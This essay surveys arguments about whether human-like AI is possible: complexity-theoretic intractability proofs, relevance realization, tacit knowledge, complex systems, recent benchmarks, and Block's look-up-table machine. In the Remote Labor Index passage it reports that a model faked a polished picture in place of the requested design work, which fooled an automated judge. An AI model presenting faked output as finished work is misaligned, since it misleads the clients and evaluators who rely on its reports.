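Computer scientists usually call a program efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n². For n = 60, n² is 3,600 but 2^n is about 10^18, and each additional input symbol doubles 2^n.

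P is the class of problems that efficient programs can solve. NP is the class of problems for which an efficient program can check a proposed solution. For example, checking a completed sudoku is easy, but completing one may be hard when the grid is very large. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for solving every problem in NP. Most experts believe P and NP are different, but no one has proved it. If they are different, no NP-hard problem has an efficient solution.

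*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) argues that complexity will prove more relevant to philosophy than computability. Almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, so computability rarely separates what a mind can do from what it can't. Differences in running time can also be so large that they amount to differences in kind, which Aaronson illustrates by comparing reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. He adds that questions about how evolution works or how children learn a language become meaningful only when resources are limited.

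In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A program can try every text of that length, but for n = 1,000 it would have at least 2^1,000 texts to check. Gödel wrote that if a machine needed only about n or n² steps, it could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Asking whether any fixed power of n steps would be enough is equivalent to asking whether P equals NP. AI systems have since proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, but this doesn't answer Gödel's question, because these systems don't find every short proof.

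Aaronson argues persuasively for the narrow premise that some program could reproduce everything a person does. A person meets only finitely many situations in a lifetime, so the program could look up each response in a table, if the table could be any size. The premise becomes a much stronger claim if the program has to fit into a real computer and respond in time.

Aaronson acknowledges that the boundary between efficient and inefficient programs is rough. A program that takes n^10,000 steps counts as efficient and one that takes 1.00000001^n steps does not, even though the second would be much faster in practice. But such cases are rare, and the classification usually agrees with experience.

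### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Even if a fast program could behave as people do, someone would have to find it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that cognition may be computation but argue that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable.

They imagine an engineer who collects examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of up to n bits, with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to use these examples to find a program of at most K bits, where K represents the available memory. They assume that the examples contain no errors, that a suitable program exists, and that the engineer may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

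This program hardly has to resemble a person. In each situation, some of the possible behaviours count as appropriate, and the program must choose one of them more often than random choice would, by a margin of at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are appropriate, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and with n = 100 and d = 2, a success rate of 1.01% is enough. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is at least 1/n^d, again for some fixed d.

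The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We must decide which. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this problem is NP-hard.

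If the engineer had an efficient learning method, we could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as a person's response.
2. Run the learning method on the examples, with K equal to k.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples.
4. Repeat this a number of times and keep the most accurate program.
5. If that program does noticeably better than a coin, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

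The learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. No such method exists unless efficient programs that use random numbers can solve everything in NP, which few experts believe.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", however impressive it seems. They argue that building a mind piece by piece won't help either. If engineers could efficiently learn the pieces and put them together, they would have an efficient method for the whole.

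### Human behaviour and arbitrary behaviour

The proof shows that no efficient method can learn from every possible source of examples, including sources whose labels have nothing to do with people. To reach a conclusion about human-like AI, one would also have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard sources.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, makes this objection by analogy. The mathematics of the proof stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of images. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks had learned to do it well by 2012. It would also show that even learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

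Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players' moves obey the rules of chess. A learning method can favour programs that fit such regularities. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij considered it important that the theorem restricts the examples to those an efficient program can generate. This restriction excludes too little to help, because it still allows sources full of ungrammatical strings that nobody would produce, and sources that scramble their answers with a cryptographic function.

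A defender could reply that people sometimes produce scrambled answers too, for example by encrypting messages with pencil and paper. A learner that saw only the original and encrypted messages might never discover the rule. Guerzhoy answers that it is far from obvious that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, and that the data may include their intermediate steps, which can make learning much easier. A learner without the secret key would also do no worse than a person who lacked it.

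Hirahara's paper shows a further limitation. In the cases that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, the labels follow rules like the one for the lamp that is on when an odd number of certain switches are on. Solving simultaneous equations quickly produces a rule that fits, but it is hard to decide whether a much shorter program would fit as well. Such a rule takes only about one bit per switch to write down, so these cases are hard only if K is smaller than roughly the length of a single input. Large AI models usually take up far more memory than their inputs.

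Some learning would still be hard without the limit on length. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes an observation Leslie Valiant made in 1984 about functions used in cryptography. No efficient program can distinguish the outputs of a pseudorandom function from coin tosses, so none can learn to predict them. If such functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, some rules are quick to follow but infeasible to learn from examples. This supports the general point behind the theorem, but not the claim about people.

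Van Rooij and colleagues respond to the apparent success of existing AI by arguing that anyone who finds a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Although careful tests do reveal differences from people, van Rooij and colleagues make the stronger claim that these systems fail even the theorem's standard, which is barely above chance. But chatbots easily meet that standard for questions of ordinary length, because they often give appropriate replies, while almost no random string of letters is an appropriate reply. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as n grows and doesn't specify the length at which the difficulty begins.

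The objection leaves open whether human behaviour is efficiently learnable. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it is.

### Hard problems with easy cases

A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every efficient program fails on some instances, but those instances may be rare or unlike any that people encounter in practice.

The satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, illustrates this. An instance is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether the letters can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. If every condition has only two parts, the problem is easy. Given "A or B", making A false forces B to be true, which may force another letter, and so on. A program can quickly check whether these chains lead to a contradiction. With three parts, making A false still leaves a choice between the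 other two, and the choices can multiply. Guerzhoy says that reasoning from arbitrary behaviour to human behaviour is like calling a particular list of conditions hard merely because the general problem is hard.

In the theorem about learning, the worst case is a whole source of examples. Requiring success only slightly above chance makes the engineer's task easier for each source, but the method must still work for the hardest source the definition allows.

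Nobody has ruled out that problems in NP are hard in the worst case but easy on average, a possibility the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo called Heuristica. Hirahara explains that a sufficiently strong version of his theorem would rule it out. Even then, a typical instance drawn from some mathematically defined source might be hard while the instances people care about were easy.

### Two hardness assumptions that failed

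Hardness results often rely on assumptions that researchers trust because nobody has found a better method. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions of this kind in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to 0. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, respectively, and the assumptions were that no method could lower these exponents.

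Claude discovered an algorithm that lowers both exponents, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. The exponents are now 1.9992 and 2.9995. The gains are so small that, ignoring constant factors, the new method halves the work for 3SUM only once the list has about 10^376 numbers.

The discovery doesn't affect P versus NP directly, because both problems were already in P. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report no improvement for the general satisfiability problem, where no known method is substantially faster than trying all 2^n combinations. An efficient method for that problem would be far more surprising than a slightly smaller exponent. But the refutation shows that decades of failure by experts can be a poor guide to what is impossible. Researchers had used the assumptions to explain why they hadn't found faster methods for many other problems, and by the same reasoning, the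 new algorithm now gives faster methods for those problems.

### What human brains show about feasibility

A human brain acts like a person in real time on about 20 watts, so some physical system can do this with modest resources. But simulating the brain's processes on a digital computer might take far more energy or time than the processes themselves. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem allows a human-like program to be efficient and concerns only the search for it.

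Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that the existence of people is also relevant to the search. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

This does not follow, because P and NP concern infinite families of instances, and evolution on Earth is a single case. Evolution might have solved an easy instance of a problem that is hard in general. It also had no fixed target, since it only had to produce organisms that survived, some of which happened to become human, whereas an engineer has to match behaviour that people already show. Still, human intelligence did arise from a physical process with finite resources, even if it took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms.

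Children provide more direct evidence about learning from examples. Within a few years, they learn to speak and behave much like the people around them. But evolution shaped their brains, so they show that a learner with a good starting point can succeed, not that such a starting point is easy to find. The human genome holds about six billion bits, and blind search through programs of that length would be hopeless. Evolution worked by keeping small improvements, and engineers can improve their systems gradually too.

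If "can" means "can with available resources", the broad premise fails even for computable problems, since no feasible program plays perfect chess on boards of every size. The narrow premise is then that a feasible program can do whatever people do when they act intelligently. This is plausible because brains already do it with limited resources, and a universal machine needs only moderately more time than the machines it imitates. The argument from Turing machines then supports the conclusion that an intelligent machine could run on hardware people could build.

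The argument from Turing machines leaves open how anyone would find a program that acts like a person. Much of the current disagreement is about this. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments about language models amount to claims that the models can't learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. No known theorem settles those claims, so the evidence has to come from training language models and testing what they can do.

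## Conversation and other tasks with no exact statement

Each equation either has a whole-number solution or doesn't, so we can ask whether a program could decide which ones do. Much of what intelligent people do has no statement that exact.

Suppose a woman phones her brother to ask when his train arrives. He sounds tired, so she asks what is wrong, and he tells her he may lose his job. She tries to comfort him. He asks what she would do, so she gives advice, and when he gets irritated she changes the subject. Her aim changes four times in a few minutes, and at the start neither of them could have said what would count as a good reply by the end.

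A computable task has to be a function from inputs to outputs. The input here could be everything the two speakers have said so far, but no rule determines which replies are right, and sensible people would disagree about some of them. The broad premise is about problems with right answers, so it doesn't cover this conversation. Step 4 of the argument from Turing machines equates intelligence with solving such problems, which seems to leave out a large part of intelligence.

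The narrow premise covers conversation. Given everything that has happened to a person, each thing they might say next has some probability. Nobody could write these probabilities down, but they don't depend on any standard of good conversation, and a program might match them closely. The lack of an exact statement therefore doesn't refute the narrow premise. To refute it, a critic would have to show that no program could converse as people do.

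### Ill-structured problems

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined a problem by a starting state, a goal, a set of possible actions and any constraints on them. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. A sliding-tile puzzle fits this definition. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) points out that even problems of this kind usually have an astronomical number of possible solutions, so people rely on rules of thumb that work well enough.

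In 1973 Simon discussed problems that do not fit the definition and called them ill-structured. One of his examples was an architect designing a house. No definite test shows whether a design is the right one, and nobody could list in advance all the shapes and materials the architect might consider.

Simon thought that people handle such problems by giving them structure as they go. The architect begins with a few requirements, such as the budget, and works on one part of the design. While working on the floor plan, the architect may remember that the house needs heating, and choosing it is a smaller problem with a limited number of options. That choice may then force a change to the floor plan. At any moment the architect is working on something fairly well defined, even though the whole task never is. Simon saw no reason a program could not work the same way, with a large memory that supplies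 new requirements when something in the current design calls for them.

This is a good answer to the complaint that aims shift during a conversation, because a program's aims can shift too. But it assumes that the memory supplies the right considerations at the right time, which may be the hardest part of the task.

### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can do this part. They say algorithms work in a "small world", where somebody has already defined every problem, while organisms live in a "large world" with no limit to what might matter. In the phone call, the sister could attend to her brother's tone, a pause, the time of day or traffic noise. The noise usually doesn't matter, but it does if he has just said he is at home.

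Jaeger and colleagues' main argument is a regress. To search for the relevant features, a program needs a defined set of features to search, but defining that set already requires a judgement about what might be relevant. If another program makes that judgement, it needs a defined set of its own, and so on. Rules of thumb don't help, because choosing the right rule requires recognising the kind of situation one is in. They conclude that recognising relevance is not an algorithmic process. They think every organism, even a bacterium, can do it because it has to keep itself alive and so has goals of its own. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI and predicts that better training data and hardware will never solve the problem.

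The regress would stop organisms too if they had to work out what is relevant before they could do anything. We know roughly how simple organisms avoid it. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by comparing the present concentration of a nutrient with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and it changes direction less often when the concentration is rising. Evolution has given it sensors for only certain chemicals, so it doesn't have to consider what else might matter. A short program can follow the same rule. More complicated programs can also start with built-in sensitivities and change them by learning, without listing everything that might be relevant.

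Jaeger and colleagues may be right that a program has no goals of its own. But people can judge what is relevant to goals they don't share. An interpreter at a business negotiation can tell which remarks matter to each side without caring who gets the better deal.

They also accept that algorithms can mimic the recognition of relevance, and deny only that an algorithm can capture it completely. The narrow premise requires a program that acts as people do, so a good enough imitation would satisfy it. *Closing the Loop* (2024) criticises them for considering only Turing machines and ignoring unconventional kinds of computation. On that view, living things are hypercomputers, which would still make the narrow premise false, but the regress supports this claim no better than the original one.

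### Skill and tacit knowledge

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that AI researchers had misunderstood skill. At the time, most of them were trying to write down facts and rules for a program to reason with. A learner driver may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road, and usually can't state a rule that covers what they do. Dreyfus thought that experts have stopped using rules, rather than learned to apply the beginner's rules faster. He also argued that every rule has exceptions that depend on context, and that adding rules about context only introduces more exceptions. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, say that Dreyfus was right from the beginning about this kind of AI.

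The computer scientist Peter Denning extends the argument in *Turing's Mistake* (2026) by appealing to tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. According to Taylor & Francis' *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Denning finds it in common sense, everyday dealings with other people, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can't tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music. A computer can work only with what somebody has encoded in a physical form, and Denning argues that tacit knowledge resists encoding.

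Denning's best evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common-sense knowledge for computers. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, but these were still not enough to make programs into experts. This is strong evidence against the method that Dreyfus attacked, but weaker evidence against machine intelligence in general, because a machine can acquire knowledge that people have not put into words.

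A program can learn to read handwriting from thousands of labelled examples, even though nobody can state exactly what makes a scribble a 4. Companies train chatbots in a similar way. The model first learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, then learns from people's judgements about which of two replies is better. Those people don't need a definition of a good reply. The trained model is an exact function from texts to probabilities of tokens, although nobody has stated exactly what task it performs.

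Denning accepts that neural networks will develop tacit knowledge of their own that people can't understand. This damages the argument, because that knowledge is encoded in a computer's memory even though nobody can articulate it. So people's inability to say what they know doesn't prove that a machine can't store it. The violinist's skill must also have some physical form in the brain and body, since practice changes it and injury can destroy it.

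Denning adds that a robot could not feel what a musician feels while playing. This may be true, but the narrow premise is about what people do, not what they feel.

### Complex systems

Learning from examples works only if past examples are a good guide to new cases. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they are in conversation and in most of human life. Their general argument has five steps:

1. An AI as capable as a person would have to emulate the human neurocognitive system, which is roughly the brain and the thinking it produces.
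2. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
4. Mathematical models of this kind are impossible for complex systems.
5. Such an AI is therefore impossible.

Faster computers would make no difference, because programs only run models and the models are missing. Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts depend on one another, it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its behaviour depends on context, and even the set of variables needed to describe it keeps changing. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture.

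They express the difficulty in terms of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling one die 6,000 times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does rolling 6,000 dice once. Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. A player who starts with $100 has four equally likely results after two rounds:

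| Rounds | Final wealth |
|---|---|
| Win, win | $225 |
| Win, lose | $90 |
| Lose, win | $90 |
| Lose, lose | $36 |

The average is $110.25, a gain of 5% a round, but three of the four results are losses. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average across players is about $13,150, while a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has about 52 cents. After 1,000 rounds, only about one player in 7,000 is ahead, and the enormous winnings of a very few keep the average rising.

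Someone who knew only the average across players would badly misjudge what would happen to any one of them. Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger in machine learning. The usual mathematical guarantees assume that a program's training examples and the cases it meets later come from the same fixed distribution, in which each kind of case keeps the same probability. Landgrebe and Smith hold that conversation has no fixed distribution from which to take adequate examples, because speakers' intentions keep changing and create new contexts. They also reject an appeal to the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. They correctly point out that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, and that it assumes there is a fixed function to approximate.

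The gamble illustrates non-ergodicity well, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are hard to model. A program of a few lines can simulate it exactly, and anyone who watches enough rounds can learn the two multipliers and their probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems lack the regularity of this simple example. But then their argument depends on irregularity rather than non-ergodicity, and they need to show that conversation has too little regularity to learn from.

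A method can also lose its guarantee and still work. A person has heard only a limited number of conversations, and the next one may be unlike any of them, but people usually manage. If human learning can cope with a changing world, change alone can't prevent a machine from doing the same.

### Is the impossibility mathematical?

Landgrebe and Smith say that artificial general intelligence is impossible in the same sense as an algorithm for the halting problem. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they give no proof of that kind. They argue that each known kind of mathematical model falls short, which shows at most that nobody can currently model complex systems adequately.

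Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply and say that success would require a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, which the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought would never come. Rapaport answers that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either. He also notes that a textbook that Landgrebe and Smith rely on heavily, by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, describes complex systems as algorithmic.

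Rapaport's objection succeeds against the claim of mathematical impossibility. Their argument still gives engineers a reason to be pessimistic, as does their objection to simulating a brain, but it does not refute the narrow premise.

Rapaport also replies that a machine may not need a model as good as the one Landgrebe and Smith demand. They require self-driving cars, for example, to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers have nothing like it. They predict that a conversation program will miss puns and answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, but people sometimes do these things too. All models leave things out, and Rapaport argues that both people and machines have to ignore most of the world to act at all. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

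Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, examines a related argument that brains are not computers. Its premises are that the world is full of complex systems that no computation can model adequately, that people cope with these systems, and that if brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling some of those systems adequately.

Jonathan Simon replies that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone with adequate models would, people don't cope, since storms still catch them by surprise. If it means something less demanding, a brain could cope by computing with rough models. Someone who sees dark clouds and takes an umbrella has made a crude forecast, and it is often good enough. Either way, the argument doesn't show that the brain does anything a computer cannot.

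He makes a similar distinction about emulating brains. A machine could work as human brains in general do without reproducing any particular brain exactly.

In their August 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to give appropriate replies in any conversation taken as a whole. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. In July 2023, Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably did give such replies, though he denied that it understood them.

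### Evidence from open-ended tasks

Landgrebe and Smith think high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, prove very little. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real faults in software. The best models scored nearly 80%, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, probably because those solutions were in their training data.

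Memorised solutions inflate models' scores, and tests that reject correct solutions, as some of these did, lower them. Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that uses unpublished software, but its problems are also longer and harder. Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed benchmarks don't show that machines lack an ability. However, they predict that tests with unseen and constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with what is absent from their training.

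General intelligence is also hard to test for because it has no exact statement. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that artificial general intelligence had arrived, but he did not specify a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no test is generally accepted.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which the player is never told the task. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to find out by acting which objects matter, what the rules are and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. AI models caught up quickly, according to results published by ARC Prize, which runs the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on 9 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% on 2 September.

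GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In a separate trial that let it write programs, the model worked much as Herbert Simon's architect does. Given a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols, checking its predictions against what happened.

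These results count against the claim that algorithms can't work out for themselves what a problem is. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that each game is still a small world, because its designers fixed the goal and the possible actions. ARC Prize said in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the games make the same demands as real-world tasks, but after GPT-6's success it stressed that they do not represent the real world's open-endedness.

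*Remote Labor Index* comes closer to ordinary work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The researchers kept 230 projects private so that models could not learn the answers in advance.

The projects have no exact standard of success. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. So they asked human judges whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. The judges agreed more than 94% of the time, so people can apply a standard consistently even when nobody can write it down.

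The best AI agent met this standard in 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By the summer of 2026, the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of this increase may have come from a better setup for the models, such as professional software and a separate AI critic that reviewed drafts before submission. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

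Models had particular trouble judging such work. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. Human judges accepted 6.25% of that model's projects, but an automated judge accepted 17.9%, partly because spotting such a fake requires opening and inspecting the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models still failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. This suggests that many failures came from missing particular skills rather than a general inability to handle loosely defined work.

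With a score of 41.3%, the model still failed on most projects. This result doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no machine will ever match human intelligence, but their prediction about unseen material looks increasingly doubtful. Real jobs inside an organisation may be harder still. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

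The Remote Labor Index also leaves out the changing requests that make conversation so hard to state as a task. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with people, so each brief stays the same throughout. A freelance architect's client, by contrast, often sees the first drawings and decides she wants a different house.

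## Giving intelligent answers from a stored table

Nobody can state exactly what makes a conversational reply good, but a conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways. In principle, people could go through them all, choose a sensible reply at every point and store the replies in a table. A machine that only looked up replies in this table would converse as well as the people who filled it. If that machine is not intelligent, there is something wrong with step 4 of the argument from Turing machines, that being intelligent is solving problems.

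### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that takes its replies from a stored table. A judge and the machine exchange typed sentences for an hour. Beforehand, the programmers list every sentence the judge might type first and write a sensible reply to each. They then do the same for everything the judge might type next, and so on, until the table covers the whole hour of conversation. To keep the personality consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

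The result is a tree of conversations, and the machine only has to track its position in the tree. Suppose the judge asks whether Aunt Bertha plays chess, and the stored reply is that she used to. If the judge then asks why she stopped, the machine prints a reply about chess. On a branch that began with smoking, the same question would get a reply about smoking, so the machine seems to follow the conversation.

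Even a short conversation needs an enormous table. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a 100-word conversation has 20,000^100, or about 10^430, possible sequences. Most of these are gibberish. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter. At roughly five bits per word, about 10^150 sequences would read like ordinary English, which is still far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

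McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that the tree for an hour-long conversation of about 50 exchanges would have about 10^17,500 branching points. The table must also record how long to wait before each reply. Aunt Bertha, the person the machine imitates, would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so instant answers would reveal that she is a machine.

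Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the cleverness belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block therefore holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He still allows that non-human ways of thinking can be intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

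*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. One difference in behaviour is that the machine has nothing to say once the hour is up. But this is a difference of degree, since, as Block points out, no human could pass a test that lasted 500 years.

Such a table makes any conversation of limited length trivially computable, and Aaronson's defence of the narrow premise relies on the same idea. Block extends it to a robot that looks up its movements, assuming that only finitely many differences in what a person sees, hears and feels affect what they do. But dull conversations and nonsense are computable in the same way, so computability can't be what makes a performance intelligent.

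If the table is not intelligent, then giving the right answers is not enough for intelligence, and step 4 is false as stated. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence has the same problem, because it depends only on the rewards an agent receives.

### Who filled the table

A defender of step 4 might reply that good answers still come from intelligence, but the programmers' rather than the machine's. Block gives the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, and so plays brilliant moves without needing to understand chess.

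A two-way radio also gives intelligent replies without being intelligent. The one difference Block sees is that the person at the other end of the radio hears the questions, while the table's programmers finish their work before the judge types anything.

McDermott argues that this delay doesn't matter. He imagines a vast team of actors who record a reply to everything the judge might say next, so that the machine only has to play the right recording. The judge is plainly talking to the actors. The actors then work two replies ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole tree in advance. However far ahead they work, the judge is still talking to them and not to a machine. McDermott therefore disqualifies from Turing's test any table that people filled in this way.

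This explains where the good answers come from, but it doesn't make the table intelligent. Block notes that a table produced by a cosmic accident, without an author, would be just as unintelligent, because it would work in the same simple way. Such an accident is extremely unlikely, but its possibility is a problem for anyone who says that intelligence consists in giving the right answers.

McDermott also suggests a way to make the table without actors. He starts with an intelligent program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. Compilers, which prepare programs to run, often speed up a loop by writing out several copies of the instructions it repeats. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, a compiler could in principle do this until no loops remained. The result would be Block's table, a gigantic tree of instructions of the form "if the judge types this, print that". The program's replies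 stay the same throughout the process, and McDermott finds no plausible point at which it stops being intelligent. He concludes that the table might be intelligent too, leaving aside whether it would be conscious.

The lack of a clear stopping point is weak evidence. If we remove grains from a heap of sand one at a time, no single removal turns the heap into something else, but we still end up without a heap. The process also works out every reply in advance. A calculator that fills in a multiplication table has to multiply, but someone who later looks up 7 × 8 does not. Similarly, it seems more natural to say that any thinking took place while the compiler was making the table.

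### Passing without an enormous memory

Nobody could build Block's table, so good conversation is much better evidence of intelligence than the thought experiment suggests. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the table is logically possible but proposes a stricter condition, that an agent be able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

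Shieber argues that a judge can use a modest sample of conversations to show that a machine has a general ability, without looking inside the machine. Suppose the judge picks 100 conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine does well in more than 75. A machine that could handle at most half of all possible conversations would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of doing this. With 1,000 conversations and the same success rate, the chance is less than 1 in 10^27.

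The judge also needs to know that the machine isn't using a complete table. Shieber generously assumes that the universe can store 10^200 bits. At five bits per word, a table that size could cover conversations of about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, because signals from distant parts of the table would arrive too late. If the table has to fit within a mile and stores a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

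Block replies that logical possibility is enough, since the view he is attacking is about what intelligence is. He is right if step 4 is a definition. But we could replace step 4 with the claim that a machine is intelligent if it does what people do with a realistic amount of memory. The table is not a counterexample to this claim. But the table also no longer helps defend the narrow premise, which now requires a feasible program, not just a computable task.

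Block has another objection to this kind of repair. If intelligence requires avoiding exponential growth altogether, people may not count as intelligent, because human thinking may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a smaller table might count too, using tricks such as storing the judge's name once instead of having a separate branch for every name. McDermott answers that nobody has found a short list of tricks that makes much difference to a tree of 10^17,500 points. Anyone who could shrink it enough would have had to solve the hard problems of artificial intelligence.

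The same arithmetic applies to chatbots, which people sometimes compare to giant look-up tables. Suppose a language model takes up 10^13 bits, a little more than a terabyte. That is less than one bit for each ordinary nine-word opening, so the model can't store a reply to every one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't supply 13 × 12. The paper also cites evidence that neural networks can memorise large amounts of random data. A model may therefore look up some answers and work out others, and asking new questions is the best way to tell the difference.

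### Turing's test as a criterion

Shieber compares intelligence to having a cold and to being fluent in Italian. A child can fake a cold by coughing and staying in bed, but nobody can fake fluent Italian for an hour, because speaking it that well is being fluent. People who accept Turing's test think intelligence is like fluency, but Block's machine suggests that it is at least a little like a cold.

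Turing claimed only that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. He recognised that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail. He also did not offer the test as a definition. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said that asking whether machines could pass was not the same as asking whether they think, but was near enough for the purpose. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot conclude that Turing's claim was about the actual world, where no complete table could exist. On this reading, Block's machine doesn't refute Turing's claim.

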